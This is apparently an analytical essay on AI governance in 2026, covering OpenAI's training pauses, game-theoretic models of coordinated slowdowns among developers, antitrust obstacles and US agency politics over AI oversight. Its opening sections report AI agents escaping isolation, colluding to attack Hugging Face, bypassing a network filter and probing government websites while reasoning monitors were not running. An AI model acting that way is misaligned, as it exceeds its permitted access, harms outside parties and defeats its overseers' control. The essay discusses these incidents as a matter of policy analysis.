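OpenAI stopped some of its work several times in the summer and autumn of 2026, after its models repeatedly escaped their restrictions. The most serious case was an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, systems that can carry out long tasks on their own. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and around 700 of them took part in the attack.

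OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests before the attack. Not For Private Gain traces the agents' use of an internal message board back to 12 May. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI fixed the fault and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the attack came the following weekend. OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible only after a week had passed and Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in.

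The company then took much stronger action, announcing on 18 August that it was slowing training and would introduce new safeguards. It cited the attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. For two weeks, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it paused the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, when it restarted the run.

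On 20 September an agent in another training run bypassed a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). By 25 September it had also said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with outside tools. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and no restart had become public by 7 October.

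OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was allowed to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

Reports attribute these decisions to OpenAI without identifying who made them. The company said the safety committee would oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but this does not show that the committee ordered any of the pauses. In September, Not For Private Gain called on OpenAI to disclose what the committee had known about the incidents and how it had responded.

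OpenAI could stop so quickly partly because it had few veto players. Management needed neither a shareholder vote nor a competitor's consent, and employees had much less reason to revolt over a short pause than over the loss of their chief executive. But the rules were the same on 27 June and 7 July, when OpenAI let the tests continue. The attack, and later the escape in September, better explain why it stopped when it did, because they made continuing seem more dangerous.

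The comparison has a weakness, because different people may have made the decisions. The staff who responded to the suspicious activity in June might not have passed their concerns to the executives who later ordered the pauses. If so, the delay arose partly because information didn't reach someone with the authority and desire to act, which another veto over releases would not have fixed.

Having fewer veto players also makes a paused run easier to restart. If management can stop a run alone, it can normally resume it alone when its view of the danger changes or the delay becomes too expensive. Requiring the safety committee to approve a restart would make a pause harder to reverse, because management would have to convince the committee that the danger had passed. The committee's existing approval right may already cover restarts, but outsiders cannot be sure without seeing the contract.

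Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its written rules for handling dangerous capabilities, further development was supposed to halt by default when a model reached a critical level. OpenAI had also said it would update the framework before any model reached that level, because the existing version did not specify the safeguards such a model would need. Not For Private Gain found that the company classified Astra as critical without making the update and was choosing safeguards as the need arose.

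The strength of a rule that makes a halt the default depends on who can interpret or amend it. If management can do both, it can replace the default whenever it believes other safeguards are good enough. The safety committee would be a stronger check if every exception needed its consent.

### Why outsiders cannot map the vetoes

Directors at OpenAI can lose their seats in a dispute over a board decision. The directors who dismissed Altman had undisputed formal power to do so, but most of them lost their seats in the settlement that reinstated him. A director who expects the same may avoid using her veto, even if she thinks a model is unsafe.

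The conditions of October 2025 make the committee's chair, Kolter, somewhat more independent. He sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, although he can attend the company's board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. In September 2026 every other nonprofit director also sat on the company's board. If the committee decides by majority vote, its other three members, who all serve on both boards, can outvote him.

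Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says that at least two directors, including Kolter, must serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year, which should reduce the overlap between OpenAI's nonprofit and for-profit boards. The deadline falls in late October 2026, and OpenAI had not named the second director when Not For Private Gain published its report. That director does not have to join the safety committee. Two directors who joined in July serve on both boards, and both run companies that buy OpenAI's services.

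Tsebelis' absorption rule suggests that a committee of company directors adds little if its members want the same as the rest of the board. But when these directors deal with safety, the conditions agreed with the California Attorney General require them to consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity, and to ignore shareholders' financial interests. The duties of their office may lead them to positions they would not otherwise take, as with the German judges in Ganghof's work.

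The nonprofit also has a lot of money at stake. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that the nonprofit would hold about 26 per cent of the company, worth about $130 billion. Not For Private Gain put the stake's value close to $200 billion in September 2026. If a delayed release lowered the company's value by 1 per cent, the nonprofit would lose about $2 billion that it could have spent on medical research or other charitable work. Its directors must disregard that loss when they make a safety decision, but outsiders cannot check whether they do.

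Kolter's testimony also does not show what the directors want. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee's judgement, or that the committee asks only for short delays that management would accept anyway. To tell which, researchers would need to know which releases the committee delayed and for how long, what management had proposed, and whether committee members had wanted more than they requested.

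Management's control of information is another difficulty, because part-time directors have to rely on employees to run tests, explain the results and notice what went wrong. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. The conditions entitle the nonprofit to the people and resources it reasonably needs, and its board makes the final decision if the company disagrees. The nonprofit could therefore demand staff for the committee, but its directors would have to be willing to use that power against a company that most of them also govern.

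Better reports from management would not have been enough in July, because management did not know about the incident either. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained that OpenAI had failed to detect it for several days. The company later acknowledged that its systems for monitoring the models' reasoning had not run on the tests involved. The agents carried out more than 17,000 actions over a weekend, or roughly four to six a minute. No board could have reviewed them one by one, even if all its members had been available and in agreement.

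A stop that has to work at that speed must be automatic. OpenAI could, for example, have its systems shut down a test whenever an agent reaches the internet without permission, and require the committee's consent to restart it. The systems would still miss some breaches, and false alarms would interrupt harmless work. But once a test had been stopped, it would stay stopped if the committee didn't decide, so management would have a reason to give the committee the information it needed.

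## Agreements among AI developers

When OpenAI stops a training run, its competitors can continue theirs. A developer that fears falling behind may therefore offer to slow down only if the others do the same. If they all set that condition, any one of them can prevent a slowdown by refusing, although no law or contract gives it a veto. Nobody needs permission to continue, so development goes on while the companies talk.

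### Three developers and one holdout

Suppose developers A, B and C are discussing whether to slow down for a year. The invented values below compare each outcome with a year in which nobody slows down.

| Who slows down | Value to A | Value to B | Value to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 4 | 4 | −1 |
| A and B only | −2 | −2 | 5 |

Developers A and B fear a serious accident, so both would gain from a joint slowdown. But if developer C carried on alone, A and B would lose customers to it and most of the danger would remain. C is less worried about accidents and has new products almost ready to sell.

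A slowdown by all three developers would be worth 7 in total, but C would lose from it and refuses, so A and B continue too. C would most like to continue while the others slow down. Neither will do so without C, but C still prefers continuing to slowing down.

C can also preserve the status quo by prolonging the talks instead of refusing an agreement. If it keeps the talks going for six months, A and B each miss a gain of 2, while C avoids a loss of 0.5 and so has an incentive to delay.

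Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares real developers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by continuing, whatever the others do. A and B are not in that position as long as each would rather slow down with the others than race ahead of them. They only need to be sure that the others will keep their word. But if racing ahead in secret were worth 6 to A, A would need policing as much as C does.

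### Ways round the holdout

The three developers could agree that the slowdown begins once any two of them have signed. C could then no longer block it, but A and B still wouldn't sign, because slowing down without C would leave each of them 2 worse off. A lower threshold helps only if the holdout has little effect on the others' payoffs. If C were so far behind that A and B would each gain 1 by slowing down without it, they could go ahead.

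A threshold of three signatures preserves C's veto, but it has an advantage over informal talks. A and B can sign on the first day without risk, because their signatures bind them only once C has signed too, and everyone can then see who is holding out. If the threshold is low and many developers are willing to sign, they may enter a war of attrition, in which each waits for enough others to sign, hoping to benefit from the added safety while continuing its own work.

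A side payment could win C over. If A and B each give it 1, perhaps as computing power or a licence to use their technology, A, B and C end up with 3, 3 and 1. C might still take the deal and keep training in secret. Suppose A and B pay at the end of the year, only if C has complied, and resume their own work as soon as they catch it cheating. C earns 1 for a year of compliance but 5 a year while it cheats undetected, so it gains by cheating unless inspectors find the breach within 2.4 months.

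A conditional agreement might be easier for C to accept. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for AI developers, includes a version in which one auditor tests several companies' models and all of them pause if any model fails. If C thinks the chance of a failure is only 10 per cent, its expected loss from signing is 0.1 instead of 1. But if a model did fail, C would lose the full 1 and would then want to leave.

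In another version of that proposal, the law requires a pause. C's consent no longer matters, but the penalty must exceed the 6 that C gains by continuing while A and B comply (the difference between 5 and −1). If the authorities catch only half of all breaches, the penalty must exceed 12. Legislators also have to pass the law, so the legislature and the president hold vetoes instead of the developers, and C can lobby them. A national law also would not bind developers abroad. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* nevertheless suggests that it may be good to regulate domestically before seeking an international agreement.

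### From a lone pledge to a common accord

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped that promise when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This moved Anthropic closer to the position of A and B, whose willingness to slow down depends on what others do.

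*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes a June essay in which Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause. The essay was about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design their own successors. A blogger dismissed the offer as "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that one rival would always refuse, and repeated the charge in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. That criticism would also apply to A and B, although both sincerely want a slowdown. A conditional offer requires nothing of a developer until somebody meets the condition, so the offer alone is weak evidence of whether the developer is sincere.

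On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. The signers argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the means to coordinate do not yet exist. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, so a company could endorse the statement without changing its behavior.

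Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), he argued that the industry must improve its models more slowly. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and by the attack on Hugging Face. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices.
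2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. The order of the steps makes sense in the three-developer example, where A and B will not slow down unless they can detect cheating. Evaluators inside each company could make cheating detectable before anyone has to slow down.

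*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman said OpenAI would adopt embedded evaluators too. But the leaders did not all mean the same thing by a slower pace. Elon Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Withholding a release would do little about Amodei's first worry, because a developer can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

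Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026).

On 29 September the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company agreed to monitor its models, give an internal team the power to check its controls, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is not a law and that it does not specify a common auditor or a single testing method.

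The accord left out the limit on the rate of progress that Amodei wanted. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, begins from the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Zuckerberg could sign that without changing his mind, and he publicly welcomed it. Because Trump and Zuckerberg both had to agree, a limit on progress was unlikely to be included, but everyone could accept controls inside each company. Members of the Antarctic Treaty similarly adopt revisions more readily than new arrangements.

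### What the companies had done by December

Anthropic carried out most of its pledge on evaluators within five weeks. On 15 October, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remained off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public.

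These terms were negotiated. CNA carried a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because the findings might reveal trade secrets. The companies also choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator that hopes to keep its access may hesitate to publish damaging findings, even if its contract allows it.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the arrangement as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. If Mowshowitz is right, the later and weaker accord gave the company a lower standard to meet. The agreements cover a first phase, so OpenAI may still widen access.

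Anthropic also delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, and that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and would move more than 100 others. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic found and fixed over 18,000 security issues during the delay and recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

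Outsiders can do little to check the delay because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. But the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement could have legal consequences. The disclosure makes it likely that the date really moved, but not that Anthropic would have been ready to start in November. METR's team may be able to check the new date.

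Anthropic's other measure is a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to make future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days from every leading developer. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the voluntary version hopelessly short, and imagines a path to dangerous AI with six more generations of models. Over six generations, the waits would add up as follows:

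| Wait after each model | Total over six generations |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days |
| 60 days | 360 days |
| 90 days | 540 days |

Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. The waits he proposes for the law would add up to roughly a year to eighteen months, but Anthropic's own would add up to less than three months. Both totals overstate the delay, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait. The 14-day rule is therefore more useful as a trial of the procedure than as a slowdown.

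The common limit on progress was still only a proposal. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), published on 30 November, set out five principles for legislation, including the waiting period. Amodei also wanted authorities to be able to stop the training or release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. He had earlier hoped that companies could arrange part of this among themselves, but he was now asking Congress to act.

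### Antitrust law as an obstacle and an excuse

Competitors that agree to produce less usually break the law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact to develop AI more slowly could look like a restriction of output. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that if courts saw the pact as a bare restriction of output, it would be illegal whatever its motive. If they saw the restriction as part of a legitimate collaboration, they would weigh its benefits against the harm to competition.

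The legal risk of an agreement therefore depends heavily on its wording. Companies that jointly fund safety research while each sets its own timetable face much less risk than companies that promise one another to slow down. A US statute on joint research gives only partial protection. The side payment in the three-developer example would be especially risky because A and B would be paying a competitor to hold back.

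The legal risk can stop an agreement that everyone would otherwise want. A and B each gain 3 after paying C. If each sees a 40 per cent chance of a legal bill of 10, the expected cost of 4 exceeds that gain, so neither signs. A government waiver would make the agreement worthwhile again, even if nobody's view of AI changed.

Developers were already worried before Amodei's essay that working together on safety could draw regulators' attention. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes this concern inside the companies and quotes Anthropic asking for official guidance on what was allowed. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* that competition lawyers warned of the same danger after the September pledges.

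There are good reasons not to grant a broad exemption. Companies that may legally agree to slow down could also agree to keep prices high or to set standards that newcomers cannot afford. Hanley and Rao call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, makes a related objection to Amodei's proposed law in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He argues that rules written around companies with large legal teams would let the established developers shut others out.

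Antitrust law restricts agreements, but it does not stop a company from delaying its own model or inviting evaluators in. Holland & Knight note that Amodei's first step requires no coordination between competitors. The law can explain why the companies have not jointly limited progress, but it is a poor excuse for training a model that the developer itself considers too dangerous.

Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). That makes it harder for OpenAI to blame the law if it fails to take steps it could take alone. The government could test whether a developer is using antitrust law as an excuse to avoid a joint limit by offering a narrow waiver for a specific plan. A company that wanted the limit would sign the plan or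 suggest changes, while one that was stalling would be more likely to cite a new obstacle.

### Why the developers have not agreed

The companies might be in a war of attrition, in which all of them want a slowdown but each hopes that another will accept the disadvantage of going first. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would erase about half of a three-month lead.

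Unlike in the two departments' dispute over a computer system, one company's concession does not end the contest. When Anthropic delays a training run, other companies can keep going, and most of the danger remains. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. But release dates are weak evidence of how fast a company is training its next model, and Anthropic also released new models in November.

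It is also unclear how much the delay cost Anthropic. Its shares rose by 7 or 8 per cent on the morning Amodei announced the delay, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day. Investors already knew about a delay from the prospectus. The company may even have gained from its reputation for caution, which Amodei says helps it to recruit.

Another possibility is that some developers are content with the fallback and are stalling. Critics suspect Anthropic itself of this. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed in September that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company can benefit from talk of restraint while it continues to grow, and an agreed slowdown might protect its lead. But a company that wanted only talk had little reason to postpone its own training or let METR publish criticism. Anthropic's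 actions are modest, but they are more consistent with wanting some slowdown that requires little sacrifice than with wanting none.

The July and September statements committed their supporters to very little, so a company could have supported them whether it was stalling or waiting for its rivals. The difference would show in what the company did when a rival met its conditions. OpenAI followed Anthropic in admitting evaluators, although on terms that may be weaker. Neither company has yet had the chance to respond to a verified slowdown by all its main rivals.

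Zuckerberg said openly that he saw no need for a slowdown, so he does not seem to be stalling. In public at least, he disagrees with Amodei about whether one is desirable. A collective agreement may add little if each developer delays its own models when they seem dangerous, as he said Meta had done. But an accident can hurt people outside the company that causes it. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how OpenAI tested its agents. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore take too little care, even if it judges the danger correctly.

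Even people who signed the July statement disagreed about how far to go. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes several of them. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberately slowing AI would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, another AI developer, wanted the companies to design them voluntarily before the government stepped in.

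Two serious objections to slowing AI development are that it postpones medical and economic benefits and that a slowdown in the United States could help China catch up. Amodei shares both concerns and considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", while Häggström thinks that stopping is the only safe course. People with such different aims could fail to agree even if antitrust law were no obstacle and everyone trusted the inspectors.

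If disagreement about the danger is the main obstacle, new evidence should change people's positions more than a rival's concession does. Altman's change of tone fits this. He had been a leading advocate of faster AI development, but Axios reports that the Hugging Face attack shook him and that he then said the industry might have to pace itself. The attack also brought political pressure, which may have influenced him too. Amodei's essay cites the same attack, but Zuckerberg remained unconvinced after it.

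What Anthropic does in January will be a better indication of its motives. If its safeguards are not ready and its competitors are pulling ahead, extending the delay would hurt it much more than the first six weeks did. A company that mainly wanted credit for caution would be tempted to declare the work finished.

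## AI decisions shared by several government agencies

A government would have to adopt and enforce the limits on AI development that Amodei proposed, and in the United States several agencies share that work. The Treasury oversees banks, the National Security Agency (NSA) defends military networks, and the Commerce Department handles export controls and technical standards. In spring 2026 these agencies and others worked on an order about the most powerful AI models, but President Trump called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony.

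### How agencies clear a decision

*Interagency clearance* is the process in which agencies comment on a draft and try to settle their differences before somebody with authority decides. An executive order, a written instruction from the president to the executive branch, usually goes through four steps:

1. A White House office or an agency drafts the text, often after asking other agencies what they could accept.
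2. The White House budget office sends the draft to the agencies for comment, and the Attorney General checks that it is lawful.
3. Officials who cannot settle a dispute refer it upwards. On national security questions, it goes from a working group to a committee of deputies and then to cabinet members.
4. The president signs the order, refuses it or leaves it on his desk.

Agencies can slow a draft at the second and third steps, but none has a formal veto. A 1962 order governing the procedure allows a draft to go to the president even if the budget director or the Attorney General disapproves, as long as a statement of their reasons is attached. Strictly speaking, the president is the only veto player. Staff still try to win over every important agency, because the president may send the draft back if he hears that his cabinet is divided.

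An adviser who can reach the president just before he signs an order does not need a vote to stop it. Suppose the president thinks the order has a 70 per cent chance of doing good, which he values at 2, and a 30 per cent chance of doing harm, which he values at −3. On average the order is worth 0.5, so he will sign. If the adviser telephones and persuades him that the chance of harm is 45 per cent, the order is worth −0.25 and he will not sign. The adviser only has to convince him that the chance of harm is above 40 per cent, so the president may drop the order even if he still thinks it is more likely to do good than harm.

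The officials who wrote the order could answer the objection only if they know about the call. Postponing also has few immediate consequences for the president, because any harm from the missing order comes later and people may not connect it with his decision. The adviser would find it much harder to get an order adopted this way, since somebody has to write it and agencies have to carry it out. His veto lasts only until somebody else changes the president's mind.

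### The order Trump would not sign

The order was largely a response to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected partners because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the outgoing head of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about it, according to WTOP's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models* (2026). Some officials publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The review had become voluntary by the time companies saw a draft.

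Companies had little time to react. E&E News' *Trump’s big AI order could land as soon as Thursday* reports that industry officials began receiving details on the night of Tuesday, 19 May, for a possible signing that Thursday. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), some executives were already flying to Washington when the White House cancelled the signing.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI adviser until March, had reportedly called Trump that morning without telling the officials in charge. The Daily Beast reported that one of those officials told Politico Sacks had supported the order until then. Trump said only that he disliked parts of the text and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

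The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also called Trump to argue against signing. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that Musk called the claim false and said he had spoken to Trump only after the president declined to sign. Meta likewise said that Zuckerberg and Trump spoke only afterwards. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* mentions a more trivial explanation from Politico, that the top chief executives could not attend the ceremony and would have sent deputies.

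Most of the evidence against Sacks comes from anonymous officials, who had a reason to blame an outsider for their project's failure. But several news organisations reported his call. In *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal account published by Hindustan Times, people familiar with the matter said that Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, had told others that Sacks persuaded Trump. The call had surprised Wiles and Bessent. They urged Trump to reconsider, and he signed a revised order without a ceremony on 2 June, twelve days after the cancelled one.

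### What changed in twelve days

The table compares the draft that Gizmodo published with the signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

| Provision | Leaked draft, May | Signed order, June |
|---|---|---|
| Government access to a model before other trusted partners receive it | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Participation | Voluntary, with a ban on reading the order as a licensing requirement | The same |
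| Who decides which models count | The NSA's director, after consulting others | The same |
| Who designs the framework | The Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cyber defence agency, after consulting others | The same, but the Commerce Secretary joins those they consult |
| Time to design it | 60 days | 60 days |

The rest of the two texts is nearly word-for-word identical. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* describes the signed version as significantly pared back, but the leaked draft already contained the ban on licensing. CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look* reports that the White House never released its original draft. Trump may therefore have refused a somewhat different text. SiliconANGLE (2026) described a version that asked for models at least 90 days before release, which would have made 90 days the minimum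 instead of the maximum.

In both texts, the window comes before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, though many reports described it as the time before public release. If those partners then had the model for a month before the public did, a 30-day review would begin about two months before the model's public release.

Gulf News, citing The Information, reported that companies had pressed for 14 days. The final figure is much closer to their request than to the draft. Sacks called the change "a game changer" because developers could take part without delaying a release. He also said the order would cover only models with a marked jump in hacking ability, not every new version.

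A shorter window also means less work for the government. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, whom Frazier and Rozenshtein cite, noted that developers had recently released six models within three months. At that rate, if every model went through the full review, the agencies would be reviewing about six models at once with a 90-day window and two with a 30-day window. The 30-day window would also give them a third of the time to find problems in each model.

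### Two fears about the fallback

Sacks and others in the industry feared that a voluntary review would become compulsory. The ban on licensing could not remove that fear, because it limits only what the June order authorises, and a later order or law could drop it. By then the government would have a secret test, trained staff and an established practice of seeing models early, so making the review compulsory would require less change. As in Dziuda and Loeper's model, accepting a mild change today can weaken a party's position in the next negotiation.

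Suppose a developer loses 1 from a voluntary review and would lose 20 from a compulsory one. If the order raises the chance of a compulsory review by 10 percentage points, the developer's expected loss is 3, of which 2 comes from that added chance. But blocking the order could instead make compulsory review more likely. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that if an AI-enabled attack came while the government had no orderly process, the White House would improvise one under pressure and overreach. The two sides thus disagreed about whether the order would make compulsory review more likely, as well as about how much regulation they wanted.

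Bessent worried that AI-led attacks could wreak havoc on the banking system, according to the Wall Street Journal. Without the order, officials could still have asked to see models informally, and the Commerce Department already had testing agreements with some developers. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite the former White House adviser Dean Ball, who called such informal access "opaque and essentially lawless". They thought the draft's drawbacks were worth accepting, although they acknowledged that a 90-day wait was a real burden in a fast race and that officials could use early access to favour some firms.

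The signed order gives nobody the power to stop a release. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns*, reported before the planned ceremony that the draft would put off deciding what to do with a model that the review found dangerous, and the June text does not settle this either. The developer can release the model once the 30 days are over, even if the agencies are still arguing or all agree that it should not be released.

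The NSA's director alone decides which models the order covers. The director has to consult the national cyber director and others but does not need their consent, so a dispute among them cannot prevent a decision. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, told WTOP that this much discretion set a dangerous precedent because a government could use it against a company it was in a dispute with. Anthropic was then in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract.

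The agencies had until 1 August to design the framework. A week later, Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details of the new process remained confidential.

### The regulator that stalled

In July, Demis Hassabis, who leads AI research at Google, proposed a more permanent arrangement in which an industry-funded body would set standards and test advanced models. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under a government agency's supervision. Later that month, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said the industry and the administration could soon agree on a similar arrangement.

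In mid-August, officials presented the idea to Trump and to leading developers. Trump telephoned Zuckerberg in the week of 17 August. A senior official told Politico that Zuckerberg opposed the plan, according to The Tribune's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog in private call*. Another person briefed on the call said that Zuckerberg had not asked Trump to drop the plan, but wanted the regulator's members to share Trump's preference for light regulation. If they did, Tsebelis's absorption rule suggests that the regulator would restrain developers little more than Trump already did.

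Musk and Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, also raised objections with Trump, the Wall Street Journal reported. They and Zuckerberg worried about who would sit on the body, and thought it could concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A company can favour regulation and still object to a regulator that its rivals might control. Many other executives supported the plan.

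The Trump administration's plan for a new AI regulator had no clear end. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that a draft order had circulated inside the administration before progress stopped. On 4 September, *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) still described two designs under consideration. By mid-September, the Wall Street Journal's sources said that Trump had not agreed to create the regulator. Without an order there would be no regulator, so he did not need to reject the plan publicly.

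Executives and officials blamed each other for the confusion in these talks. Executives said the government's direction kept changing. Officials replied that they could not build a consensus while the industry was divided and its leaders went straight to Trump. Vice President JD Vance was suspicious of companies that begged for regulation, and said their doing so felt "a bit of a Trojan horse".

### The Super Intelligence Force

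In early October, soon after developers had signed the voluntary White House accord, Trump created a task force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it was to consult consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure operators as well as AI companies. The task force, which Trump called the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026).

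The Force brings several of the earlier opponents into one group. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is one of three vice chairs, and Sacks is an outside participant. In May, Hegseth thought the draft order was too weak, while Sacks thought it went too far. If they argue with each other before a proposal reaches Trump, a late objection should at least surprise fewer people.

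But the Force can only make recommendations. It has 120 days, until February 2027, to report, and nothing takes effect if Trump ignores the report. One question in its charter is whether the law should require developers to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards.

RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that the Force, at its first meeting, asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to examine risks to cybersecurity and infrastructure, risks from biology and other dual-use research, and risks from models that escape control. Sacks co-chairs the council, so he can influence its advice both before and after the Force receives it. Referring a technical subject to experts is a sensible first step, and a fixed date for the report prevents the referral from going on indefinitely. But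 it also lets Sacks, an opponent of regulation, help frame the question.

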